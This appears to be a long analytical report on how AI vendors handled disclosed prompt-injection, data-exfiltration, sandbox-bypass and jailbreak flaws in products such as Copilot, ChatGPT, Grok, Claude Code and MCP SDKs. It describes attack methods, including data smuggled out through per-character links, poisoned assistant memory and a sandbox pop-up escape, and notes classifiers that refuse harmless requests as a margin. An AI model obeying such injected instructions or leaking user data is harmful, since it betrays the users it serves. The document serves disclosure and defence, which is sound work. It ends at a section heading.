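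xAI's response was the weakest, at least on Adversa's account. Adversa reported the leak on 3 June 2026, both directly and through xAI's bounty programme on HackerOne. It says that xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix, then didn't answer messages on 4 and 10 August. Adversa published on 20 August without the working instructions, 78 days after the report and 12 days short of the customary 90. By then it had no agreed date to wait for, but it also gave xAI slightly less time than many researchers would.

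Adversa has a commercial interest here, because it sells a product that it says stops this attack in coding agents, but Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported on 20 August that Grok was still leaking the data. xAI had dismissed similar findings before. Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* quotes an earlier researcher who answered xAI's questions about prompt injection for several weeks before xAI closed every issue as "Informational". Willison concluded that xAI didn't seem to take the problem seriously. The later case looks similar, but xAI's silence towards those who reported the flaw doesn't prove that nobody at the company was working on it.

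### When a vendor fixes a leak without telling users

A silent fix is one the vendor releases without telling users about the flaw. How much this matters depends partly on who controls the software.

Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so its change to the product reached every customer at once. The CVE record marks Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service" and lists no version to upgrade to. The heise article *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* explains that customers did not need to do anything and that Microsoft published the notice only for transparency. A vendor of a hosted service can reasonably skip a notice whose only purpose is to get people to install a fix.

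But fixing a flaw doesn't recover data that has already leaked. A customer who knew how EchoLeak worked could search old mail for suspicious messages, and a Gemini user who knew about the calendar leak could look for events they hadn't created. People who never hear of the flaw have no reason to look. The vendor may be able to check its own records for signs of an attack, as Microsoft implied it did, but then customers have to trust the vendor's search.

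Silence is more harmful when users update the software themselves, because anyone still running an old version keeps the flaw even after the vendor fixes it. Many projects "pin" a tool to one version so that nobody can change the code they run without their knowledge, but pinning also keeps out fixes. The sample set-up in Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* instead follows the newest version, so projects that copied it would get Anthropic's change automatically. Guan told Lyons that he knew of users pinned to a vulnerable version.

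A CVE would help these users because companies use automated scanners to look for software with known flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that a scanner won't flag a flaw without a CVE, and that a security team without an advisory has nothing to track. If someone has already stolen a key, updating isn't enough, because the key may keep working until its owner replaces it. Lyons describes how the attacker could also have hidden the theft by changing the malicious title back to something like "fix typo" and deleting the agent's comment.

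Google did warn users of this same product, the Gemini agent for GitHub, about a different flaw that other researchers had reported. Its advisory, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* reproduces, says that most users will receive the corrected version automatically and encourages anyone who has pinned an older one to upgrade and check their settings. The flaw also has a CVE, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists with the maximum score of 10. It involved a malicious configuration file, which fits the usual idea of a software bug better than a persuasive comment does, but users with pinned versions needed the same kind of warning in both cases.

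### The arguments for and against silence

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft didn't respond to Lyons's questions about the coding agents in April. Anthropic did explain itself in May, in a dispute about Claude Code, a coding assistant that people install on their own computers. Claude Code has a network sandbox that is supposed to let it contact only the sites its user has approved. Guan found that a specially written site name could get past the sandbox. An attacker who combined this with a prompt injection could make the assistant send credentials or source code to any server.

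Anthropic said in its defence that it had found the flaw first. According to *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the company told SecurityWeek that it published the corrected code on 27 March 2026 and released it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. It therefore closed his report as a duplicate. An Anthropic spokesperson adds in *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) that "anyone can view" the change in the public code.

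Guan accepts that timeline but objects that Anthropic published no CVE or advisory for the flaw and didn't mention it in the release notes. Publishing the corrected code without an explanation may help attackers more than users. Few users read every code change in a tool they have installed, but attackers looking for new flaws have much more reason to, and they could use the correction to work out how to attack people who haven't updated.

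An official advisory could also give the first safe version and how long users had been exposed. Anthropic says version 2.1.88 contains the fix, but Guan says the flaw lasted until 2.1.90. Someone running 2.1.89 would want to know which is right. Guan advises anyone who ran the affected set-up on a machine holding credentials to treat the whole period of exposure, more than five months, as a possible leak.

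Anthropic had a different reason for limiting the notice about an earlier sandbox flaw. A setting that was meant to block all outside connections instead allowed all of them. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025, and the flaw received a CVE, but only for the library that provides the sandbox. Lyons reports that Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code and that Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library". (Lyons credits Guan with finding this flaw, while SecurityWeek credits another researcher.)

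This is a normal way to assign CVEs and avoids giving one flaw a separate number for every product that contains it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) also lists the flaw as low severity (1.8), which makes a more prominent warning harder to justify. Guan replies that most Claude Code users have never heard of the library. A company that had told Claude Code to block everything would have wanted to know that it was blocking nothing, whatever the score. Anthropic could have kept the single CVE and mentioned the flaw in Claude Code's release notes.

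For prompt injection itself, vendors have a better argument against CVEs. A CVE record usually lists the version that fixed the flaw, and neither Anthropic nor Google could honestly claim that a new version stops every malicious comment. Anthropic told Guan that its review agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In its documentation, Anthropic now tells users to run the agent only on changes from trusted people, and recommends requiring approval before it runs on work from outside contributors. That advice is probably more useful than a version number to someone setting up the agent, but a team that installed it months earlier may never see the advice.

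Guan told Lyons that issuing a CVE and not issuing one can both be reasonable, "but the advisory is a must". A vendor can publish an advisory without claiming to have solved the problem. Anthropic could have told existing users that a stranger's proposed change might have exposed their keys, that the company had blocked one way of doing this, and that anyone who had let the agent review outsiders' work should replace their keys.

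## When do developers say that reported behaviour is intended?

Anthropic told Guan that it hadn't designed its review agent to withstand prompt injection. A developer who answers this way accepts that the behaviour occurs but doesn't consider it a flaw. Developers usually call such behaviour "expected", "by design" or "working as intended", and they can mean three different things by this. Suppose a coding assistant reads a malicious web page and deletes a folder. Its developer might defend the design (the assistant is supposed to be able to delete files), point to the user's consent (the user clicked "allow"), or hold someone else responsible (the company that made the file tool should have protected the folder). Evidence against one of these claims may not disprove the others. If the "allow" button didn't mention deletion, the user didn't consent to it, but people may still want an assistant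 that can delete files.

OX Security, which sells software security tools, reported a weakness in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI assistants to other software. Between them, the developers who responded gave all three answers.

### How MCP can run a stranger's command

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted it. An MCP server is a program that gives an assistant access to a resource such as a database or a folder of files. It can run on a distant computer or on the same machine as the assistant's software. For a local server, that software normally uses a method called STDIO (standard input/output), in which it starts the server by running a command from its settings and then exchanges text with it.

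Anthropic also created official software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code for building products on MCP. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that these kits pass any command they receive to the operating system. If the command starts an MCP server, the connection opens. If the command deletes files instead, the kit reports an error only after the command has run.

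This is harmless when a programmer has written a fixed command into the product, but dangerous when the product lets somebody else supply the command. OX first noticed the behaviour in GPT Researcher, a research tool that let users enter their own commands. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, OX initially suspected a component from LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's code.

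OX published its findings on 15 April 2026. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four kinds of attack:

- **Open settings pages.** Some products accept a command through a web page. LangFlow, which IBM owns, gave a session token to anyone who asked, and OX found 915 copies of it on the public internet.
- **Weak filters.** Flowise and Upsonic allowed only a few approved commands, but an attacker could tell one of the approved commands to run any other.
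- **Hidden options.** The web forms of Letta and DocsGPT offered only remote MCP servers. Their systems still accepted a local one if an attacker edited the message that the form sent.
- **Prompt injection.** A malicious web page could make Windsurf, an AI code editor, add a server to its own settings file and run the attacker's command.

OX ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. It also submitted a harmless test server to 11 directories where developers look for MCP servers. Nine published it without a security review, according to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (bdtechtalks).

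The numbers in the title of OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* are less solid. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX found about 7,000 public servers with STDIO active and extrapolated from them to 200,000. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists 73 million downloads for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, and the download figure in OX's title seems to be their sum. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so one installation could count twice. A download also doesn't mean that a machine is vulnerable, because the attack works only where a stranger can influence the command. Abderrahmane Smimite, who used OX's advisory to audit his own MCP server, makes a similar point in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, calling OX's work worth reading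 but its technical finding narrower than the headline might suggest.

The advisory lists 12 CVEs for products that OX examined and five for related flaws that other researchers reported separately. None of the 17 is for the official SDKs. OX's summary of ten affected products lists three as patched, one (Upsonic) as having added a warning, and the other six only as reported. VentureBeat adds that Flowise had also released a fix by 1 May.

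### What OX requested and what Anthropic replied

OX first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. It suggested that developers list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from those. A milder suggestion was that the SDK run arbitrary commands only if a developer had switched on a setting whose name made the danger obvious. flyingpenguin, a blog whose author makes a security product for AI agents, lists two more proposals, which were to block high-risk commands by default and to require directories to verify who had published a server. Anthropic declined to change the design. OX says it then told Anthropic that it planned to publish, and Anthropic didn't object.

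Anthropic's exact reply is hard to establish. flyingpenguin quotes the company as believing that the design "does represent a secure default". The odd wording looks like a copying error, but OX also says that Anthropic called the design a secure default and held developers responsible for checking the commands. VentureBeat cautions that this account comes from OX and that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on record. Anthropic didn't respond to VentureBeat's request for comment.

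ITPro quotes a different statement that Anthropic made to OX, in which Anthropic says the flaw is not valid because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". This was probably about coding assistants such as Claude Code, which ask the user before they edit a settings file. It can't be about LangFlow, where an attacker needs nobody's permission.

### Is the design reasonable?

VentureBeat explains the case for Anthropic's design in more detail than Anthropic has in public. STDIO exists to start programs on the user's own machine, and anyone who controls the settings that determine which programs start could usually run commands on the machine anyway. In their security policy, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol similarly argue that a malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it, and they warn that STDIO "is not a sandbox".

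This is convincing for a programmer who edits the settings on their own laptop. On a public LangFlow server, however, strangers who have no other access to the machine can edit the settings. Anthropic could fairly answer that LangFlow's developers gave strangers that access, but it would then be arguing that someone else is responsible for using the design safely, rather than defending the design itself.

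VentureBeat also gives the practical argument that restrictions would either stop STDIO from doing its job or move the attack into whatever program it starts. The Flowise case gives this some support. Flowise filtered commands and OX still got through, which flyingpenguin uses to show that product builders can't solve the problem by themselves. But the same failure counts against adding a list of approved commands to the SDK, because attackers might get round Anthropic's list too.

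OX's suggestion of complete, prewritten commands would give stronger protection, because a stranger couldn't add anything to them. But it would also stop products from letting users connect any server they like, which is the purpose of some products.

The warning setting would block less but also break less. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that MCP could block arbitrary commands by default and still let developers enable them. But an SDK receives the same text whether a programmer wrote the command or a stranger typed it, so it would probably have to require the setting in both cases, and many developers would switch it on out of habit. Still, they would have seen a warning, and anyone reviewing the code later could search for the setting. That seems worth a little extra work for developers, and STDIO could still start any program.

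### Did the user agree?

OX found that a malicious server could be added to the settings of several coding assistants, including Windsurf, Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. Windsurf made the change without asking the user, whereas the other four asked the user to approve at least one step first. Only Windsurf received a CVE among the assistants OX tested. OX explains that the other developers don't count the behaviour as a vulnerability if the user has explicitly allowed the change.

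VentureBeat argues that approval isn't informed consent if the screen shows a change to a settings file without explaining that the change will run a command. Someone who has asked an assistant for help with a web page may well assume the edit is part of that work. A developer who relies on consent should therefore show the command and explain that it will run on the user's computer.

The user's consent is not a defence for products like LangFlow, because the user who submits the command is the attacker, and the command harms the server's owner.

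MCP itself can't make products ask for the user's consent either. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the specification acknowledges this and leaves consent to the products that use the protocol. Anthropic controls the approval screen in Claude Code, but not the screens in other companies' products.

### Who should make it safe?

The developers who rejected OX's report generally said that someone else was responsible. flyingpenguin quotes LangChain's reply that whoever builds an application must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP's maintainers replied that STDIO starts programs "by design, per the MCP specification", which Anthropic wrote. Some developers told OX that their products ran commands inside a sandbox, where an attacker couldn't reach other users' data. OX accepts this but notes that an attacker could still use the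 sandbox's computing power to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other attacks.

Anthropic's responsibility depends on which of its roles is in question. It wrote the standard, created the official SDKs and makes products that use both. The argument that a protocol can't control every use is a good defence of the standard, which is a set of rules for exchanging messages. It is a weaker defence of the SDKs, because their maintainers could add a safer default without forbidding anything the standard allows. OX obscures this difference by asking for a "protocol-level" change, since most of the changes it describes are to the SDKs. Anthropic had also donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX's first message, so it may not have been able to change the standard alone.

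The best argument for changing the SDKs is the number of developers who made the same mistake. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that a failure repeated across so many independent products "stops being a developer mistake". OX's researchers told ITPro that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security specialists, can't each be expected to discover the risk. Patching individual products also doesn't protect new ones, since a company could update LiteLLM and then connect another product that accepts commands in the same unsafe way.

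When someone reports a flaw in one of the MCP project's official SDKs, the maintainers check whether the other SDKs share it and coordinate the fixes and advisories. But this process applies to behaviour that the maintainers accept as a vulnerability, and the project's policy refers to a list of intentional behaviours that don't qualify.

Later findings give some support to those who hold product builders responsible. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. Its co-founder Noa Hen said they came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP, not from the protocol itself. One flaw let researchers bypass some authentication checks in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product and perform unauthorised operations in a test account. AWS confirmed the flaw in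 October 2026, told users to upgrade and thanked the researcher. By late November, fixes were available for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed.

Alt Security's published examples involve weaknesses, such as faulty authentication, that differ from those in OX's. A safer STDIO default would not have prevented the AWS flaw, but that is no reason to keep the current default. According to TechInformed, the US National Security Agency (NSA) also attributes much of the risk to implementation, including weak access controls and poor approval steps. But NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) covers concerns about MCP's design as well as its implementation, and describes gaps to close before anyone relies on the protocol in security-critical settings.

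Developers who let strangers supply commands are responsible for that choice, and OX itself labels it "bad practice" in its sample code. But the SDK maintainers can do more than any single product builder to make the mistake less common.

### When a "Viewer" can control a machine

Google also used the phrase "working as intended" in reply to a report about Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building and running AI systems. Vertex AI relies on service agents, accounts that Google creates so that its services can work with a customer's data. These accounts often have broad permissions. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes two ways for someone with few permissions to take over such an account. Shparaga and Hasson work for XM Cyber, which sells tools for finding such routes through a network.

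The first involves Ray on Vertex AI, which customers use for large computing jobs. A person with the read-only "Vertex AI Viewer" role could click a link in Google's console and gain full control of the main machine in a group. They could then copy the service agent's access token and use it to read and change the customer's stored files and databases. The researchers couldn't use the token to manage accounts or permissions.

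The second involves Agent Engine, which runs customers' AI agents. Someone with permission to update an agent could put malicious code in one of its tools. When the agent used the tool, the code could take over the service agent, which had access to all the chat sessions and the agents' stored memories.

Google's reply is easier to defend for Agent Engine, because anyone who can update an agent's code can naturally run code, although an administrator may not expect that person to gain access to everyone's chats. The reply is hard to defend for Ray on any of the three grounds. An administrator who grants a role called "Viewer" has agreed to let someone look, not to let them control a machine. The customer can restrict the role, but Google chose what it includes and put the link in its console.

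### Did any developer change its mind?

Despite its refusal, Google forwarded XM Cyber's report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later showed how an attacker could misuse the default permissions of an agent in Agent Engine. Google has since revised its documentation to explain more clearly how Vertex AI uses accounts and resources, according to Abinaya (2026), an editor at Cyber Security News. Google now recommends that customers replace the default service agent with an account of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs.

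Anthropic also changed its guidance but not its design. Nine days after OX's first message, the company updated its security policy to recommend caution with STDIO adapters. OX's researchers said the update "didn't fix anything", while Rees called it a meaningful step. As of 1 May 2026, VentureBeat reported no change to how STDIO runs commands. GitHub came closer to reversing its position when it reopened Guan's report on its Copilot Agent, but it still classified the leak as a known limitation.

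## Can prompt injection be fixed at its cause?

Some developers have a technical reason for treating prompt injection as a limitation of their products rather than a bug they can fix. A language model receives one sequence of text that combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any email or web page it reads, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read.

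### The comparison with databases

Databases once had a similar problem. Most of them take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting the name a customer types into a ready-made command. A customer could type a name followed by a second command, such as one to list everybody's orders, and the database would run both. Security engineers call this SQL injection. Programmers prevent it with a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the customer's text separately to fill the blank. The database then searches for the whole text as a name and never runs any of it as a command.

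In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that language models do not separate instructions from data. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it. In David C's example, a recruitment system instructs a model to score a CV, but the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model processes both instructions in the same way.

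Developers can train a model to give priority to its real instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for attacks. David C accepts that such methods help, and cites Microsoft's finding that marking outside text makes injection harder. But the marks are more text for the model to interpret. He is especially wary of filters for known phrases, because attackers can reword their instructions. He concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. This is his judgment about how language models work, and he presents it as a strong possibility.

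Even a perfect label for outside text wouldn't be enough to fix prompt injection, because users often want an assistant to follow instructions that someone else wrote. A person who uploads a tax form wants the assistant to obey "enter the amount in whole pounds" but not "send a copy to this address", and both instructions could be in the same document. The shop's website doesn't have to make this distinction, because it should never run a customer's name as a command.

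SQL injection also shows how long a good fix can take to spread. According to David C, researchers first described these attacks in the 1990s, they peaked around 2010, and they became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

### Copilot and the link that types for the user

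In January 2026, the data security company Varonis published *Reprompt*, which describes an attack on the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. A web link could contain a question for Copilot, and clicking the link submitted it. An attacker could use such a link to give Copilot instructions as if the victim had typed them. Copilot would then send some of the victim's personal data to the attacker's server by including it in a web address that it fetched from there. The server's replies contained instructions to send more, such as the victim's location and a summary of their last conversation. This could continue after the victim had closed the Copilot tab.

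Microsoft had a safeguard against such leaks, but it covered only the first request. In Varonis's test, the instructions told Copilot to do everything twice. Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address in the first request but left it in the second. Varonis thinks Microsoft probably limited the check to save time.

Microsoft confirmed that it had patched the flaw, but Varonis doesn't say what the patch changed. Varonis recommends that safeguards also cover repeated and follow-up requests. That would stop the trick of asking twice, but Copilot could still treat an attacker's instructions as the user's.

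Varonis had already told Microsoft about another attack in December 2025. That attack, described in Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), also starts with one click on a Copilot link. This time, an ordinary link only filled in the question and waited for the user to press Enter, but an undocumented addition to the link submitted it automatically. The researchers learned about the addition from Copilot's explanations of why automatic submission was impossible. The need for this addition suggests that Microsoft had restricted ordinary links but missed another setting that submitted questions automatically, although Varonis doesn't say so.

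Once the question ran, Copilot could search the victim's connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive, encode what it found and send it out in a web address. Varonis says the encoding helps the data get past filters that look for passwords and similar patterns. Checking every request for such patterns might therefore also have failed.

Microsoft had to repair the same product again after Varonis reported CoSnitch, and it released the second set of patches on 18 August 2026, about eight months after the report. Varonis reported CoSnitch before it announced the Reprompt patch, so CoSnitch doesn't show that someone studied that patch and got round it.

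The details of those patches are not public. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions about* reports that the flaw received a CVE and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and speculates that Microsoft told Copilot not to explain its safeguards. If Microsoft did only that, the weakness is still there but harder to find.

When Varonis published Reprompt, it said the attack didn't affect customers using the business version of Copilot. In June 2026, it published SearchLeak, which used a similar link to take emails and files from those customers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that Microsoft rated this flaw critical.

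Ordinary web code can fix the part of these attacks that depends on a link. Copilot's website passes the question in the link to the model as the user's own, so the model can't distinguish it from one the victim wrote, but the website can check where the click came from. OpenAI fixed a similar flaw in ChatGPT in April 2025. *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, by the security company Tenable, reports that OpenAI's new protection relies on a label that browsers attach to requests to show whether they started on another site. Every user had the fix 15 days after Tenable reported the problem.

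But a check on links wouldn't stop another part of CoSnitch. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on that page could add the attacker's instructions to Copilot's long-term memory. These instructions would then influence every later conversation until the user found and deleted them. In one demonstration, Varonis got Copilot to tell a user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. The user did ask for the summary in this attack, which succeeded because Copilot treated part of the page as an instruction.

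### ChatGPT and the ready-made links

ChatGPT is a clearer example of a flaw returning after a fix. Radware, another security company, reported a flaw called ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that it had been fixed. The attack used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that researches a question in many steps and can search the user's mailbox. An attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim asked for research involving their inbox, ChatGPT added personal data to the attacker's web address and opened that address. According to SecurityWeek, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so security tools on the victim's own network would probably have missed it.

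According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening links exactly as it received them. ChatGPT would refuse to add anything to a link, even when explicitly told to. This blocked ShadowLeak, which depended on adding the victim's name and address to a link.

On 26 September, 23 days after hearing from OpenAI about the fix, Radware reported a way round the restriction. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email contains 37 finished links, one for each letter and digit and one for the space. ChatGPT opens the links in the order that spells out the private data, and the attacker's server records the sequence. ChatGPT complies with OpenAI's restriction on writing data into an address because it never changes a link, but its choice of links still sends the data.

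Radware found a similar gap in the rules for ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. Radware reversed the order, so that ChatGPT read its memory before opening Gmail. If the victim shared a malicious file with ChatGPT once, the file could add an instruction to ChatGPT's memory to read the attacker's email before answering any later message.

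Bugcrowd, the platform that received the report for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days. By Radware's timeline, OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* says OpenAI restricted which links from emails the agent may open. This fix is broader than the first because it keeps attackers from supplying a link for each letter of the alphabet. But Radware also got instructions into ChatGPT through shared files, so a rule that covered only emails would leave attackers another route to try.

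### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises containment, which means expecting some attacks to succeed and limiting what the assistant can do by using ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Developers can also watch for failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed.

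OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting it launched for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the mode "deterministically disables" features an attacker could use to get data out. For example, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. That rule would make ZombieAgent's links useless, however the attacker wrote them.

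Users of the mode lose Deep Research, agent mode, most images in answers and ChatGPT's ability to download files for analysis, and web results may be out of date. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. Willison (2026) welcomed it but concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from taking data. He quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who accepts that the mode makes ChatGPT less useful but thinks it is worthwhile for people at higher risk.

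Lockdown Mode doesn't stop the injection itself. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that hidden instructions in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still change an answer. The applicant who hides "approve this CV" in white text could still succeed, because no data has to leave ChatGPT. The page also says OpenAI can't guarantee that no data will escape.

Connected apps are one remaining risk. In company accounts, administrators decide which apps still work in Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI advises them not to allow any action whose results an attacker might see. The calendar leak in Google's Gemini relied on such an action.

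### Was the Lockdown Mode bypass a fault in the model?

In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) described a way past these limits. The security company Check Point found it in the window where ChatGPT previews a web page it has written. OpenAI ran the preview in a sandbox, which was supposed to keep the page's code away from the rest of ChatGPT and make the code ask the user before contacting outside sites.

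TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains how the sandbox failed. OpenAI had intercepted the page's direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups and let them run outside the sandbox. Check Point avoided the interception by putting a second frame inside the page and opening the pop-up from there. Code in the pop-up could then contact any site.

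An attacker could exploit this by getting someone to chat with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app, the pop-up opened without a click and could send the user's messages to the attacker. The attacker could also show a fake update or login page.

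The flaw was in ordinary web code. A custom GPT is supposed to follow its maker's instructions, so when the attack came through one, even a model that perfectly separated data from instructions could have written the malicious page.

OpenAI could therefore fix this flaw at its cause. Clubic reports that OpenAI removed the two faulty permissions on 18 September, and that Check Point retested its technique and found that it no longer worked. OpenAI made the change on its own servers.

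This supports containment in one respect, since engineers can correct a bad permission far more easily than a model's behaviour. But they have to close every way out. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel in the Code Execution* (2026) had already described another in March, a hidden internet connection from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code.

### Do developers expect to solve it?

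OpenAI calls prompt injection "a challenging research problem" and says that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some features that use the internet. It labels these features "Elevated Risk" and plans to remove each label once better security makes the feature safe enough for general use. So OpenAI seems to think the risk can become acceptable for most people, which is a more modest aim than removing the cause. Anthropic told Guan that it hadn't hardened its review agent against prompt injection, but it was describing only that product and made no prediction about the problem in general.

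OpenAI also advises users of its browser agent to give it specific tasks, because broad ones make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent "even when safeguards are in place" (Fortune, 2025). The browser has a mode in which the user must confirm sensitive actions such as payments.

Asking users to confirm an action helps only if they can trust what the screen shows. The Hacker News describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat that exploits users' trust in confirmation messages to get harmful code approved. It also lists a bypass of BrowseSafe, which the AI company Perplexity uses to protect its browser from prompt injection.

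### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

Some designs go further than a general lockdown by restricting the assistant according to whose text it is reading. David C points to 2025 work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and to a later paper that sets out designs for different uses. He also recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only the permissions of the person whose text it is processing.

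A shop could apply this rule to the assistant that reads its customers' complaints. The assistant could see the orders of the customer who wrote the message, but nobody else's. It couldn't issue a refund itself. It could only choose from a fixed list of requests and pass the choice to a separate program, which would check the order before paying. A customer could still lie about a broken kettle, but hidden text in the message couldn't make the assistant reveal another customer's address.

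The assistant would also become less helpful. If a customer wrote that the courier had left the parcel with a neighbour and asked the shop to ring her, the request might not fit anything on the list, and staff would have to deal with it. An email assistant under the same rule could summarise a stranger's message but couldn't then search the user's files for the document the stranger wanted, which many people would want it to do.

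David C doesn't say how many attacks these designs stop or how many ordinary tasks they prevent, and a company would need both figures to decide whether the protection was worth it. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

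## Do fixes for reported jailbreaks last?

Fixes aimed at one prompt have tended to last only until somebody reworded it. Anthropic's newer models resist most old public jailbreaks, but attackers who keep adjusting their requests still get through. Limiting an assistant's links and tools does little against most jailbreaks, because the harm is in the answer and the attacker is the user who reads it. The developer has to make the model refuse or block the answer before it reaches the user.

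### Blocking, retraining and classifiers

A developer can respond to a reported jailbreak by blocking the reported text, retraining the model on reported examples or adding a safety classifier.

Blocking a reported prompt stops that exact text and perhaps close copies. It rarely affects ordinary users, because people don't type page-long jailbreaks by accident. However, someone who pastes the prompt into a chatbot to ask what it does may get a refusal.

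Retraining may also teach the model to refuse similar prompts that nobody has reported, but how far this will extend is hard to predict. The model may also start refusing innocent requests that look like the attacks. If most of the reported jailbreaks were short stories, the model might be more likely to refuse a crime novelist's request for a poisoning scene.

A classifier can generalise further because it judges what a request or answer is about. One that recognises instructions for making a nerve agent can block them whether the user asked through a story or a fake exam paper. Classifiers also cause wrongful refusals, some of them deliberate. Anthropic says its classifiers block some harmless and low-risk requests as a "safety margin" around dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its previous models.

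### The attack strings of 2023

Until 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a computer to generate strings of odd-looking text that a user could add to a harmful request. They developed the strings on freely available models, then tried them on commercial ones with 388 harmful requests. At least one string worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Without the strings, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests, GPT-4 with 8%, and the other two with none.

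The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published, and expected that the examples in the paper would "likely cease to function". Metz (2023), writing in the New York Times, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic learned of the attack earlier in the week it was published, which gave them a few days to respond, compared with the 90 days software companies often get. On 27 July, the day the research came out, Willison (2023) tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT and it still worked.

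Blocking the published strings would not have stopped the researchers for long. They had withheld other strings, and Zico Kolter, one of the team, told Metz that people could create "as many of these attacks as you want" in a short time. Kolter based this prediction on how the method works. The paper appeared too soon after the disclosure to include a test of new strings on repaired chatbots.

Two smaller results in the paper support Kolter, though. Claude's chat website appeared to have a filter that rejected many of the requests before they reached the model, and the researchers seemed to get around it by adding a step to the conversation. One of the researchers also took up to 30 seconds to reword each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, and nearly all of them then worked.

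None of the companies told Metz that it had a general solution. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said "there is more work to be done", and OpenAI and Google said they were continuing to improve their safeguards.

Zou and colleagues suggested training models on such attacks as the natural next step, but left open whether it would work. Image recognition researchers have had the most success with this kind of training, but developers still almost never use the researchers' best defences, because these take a lot of computing power, make the system less accurate and usually protect against only a narrow range of attacks.

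### How long did shared prompts keep working?

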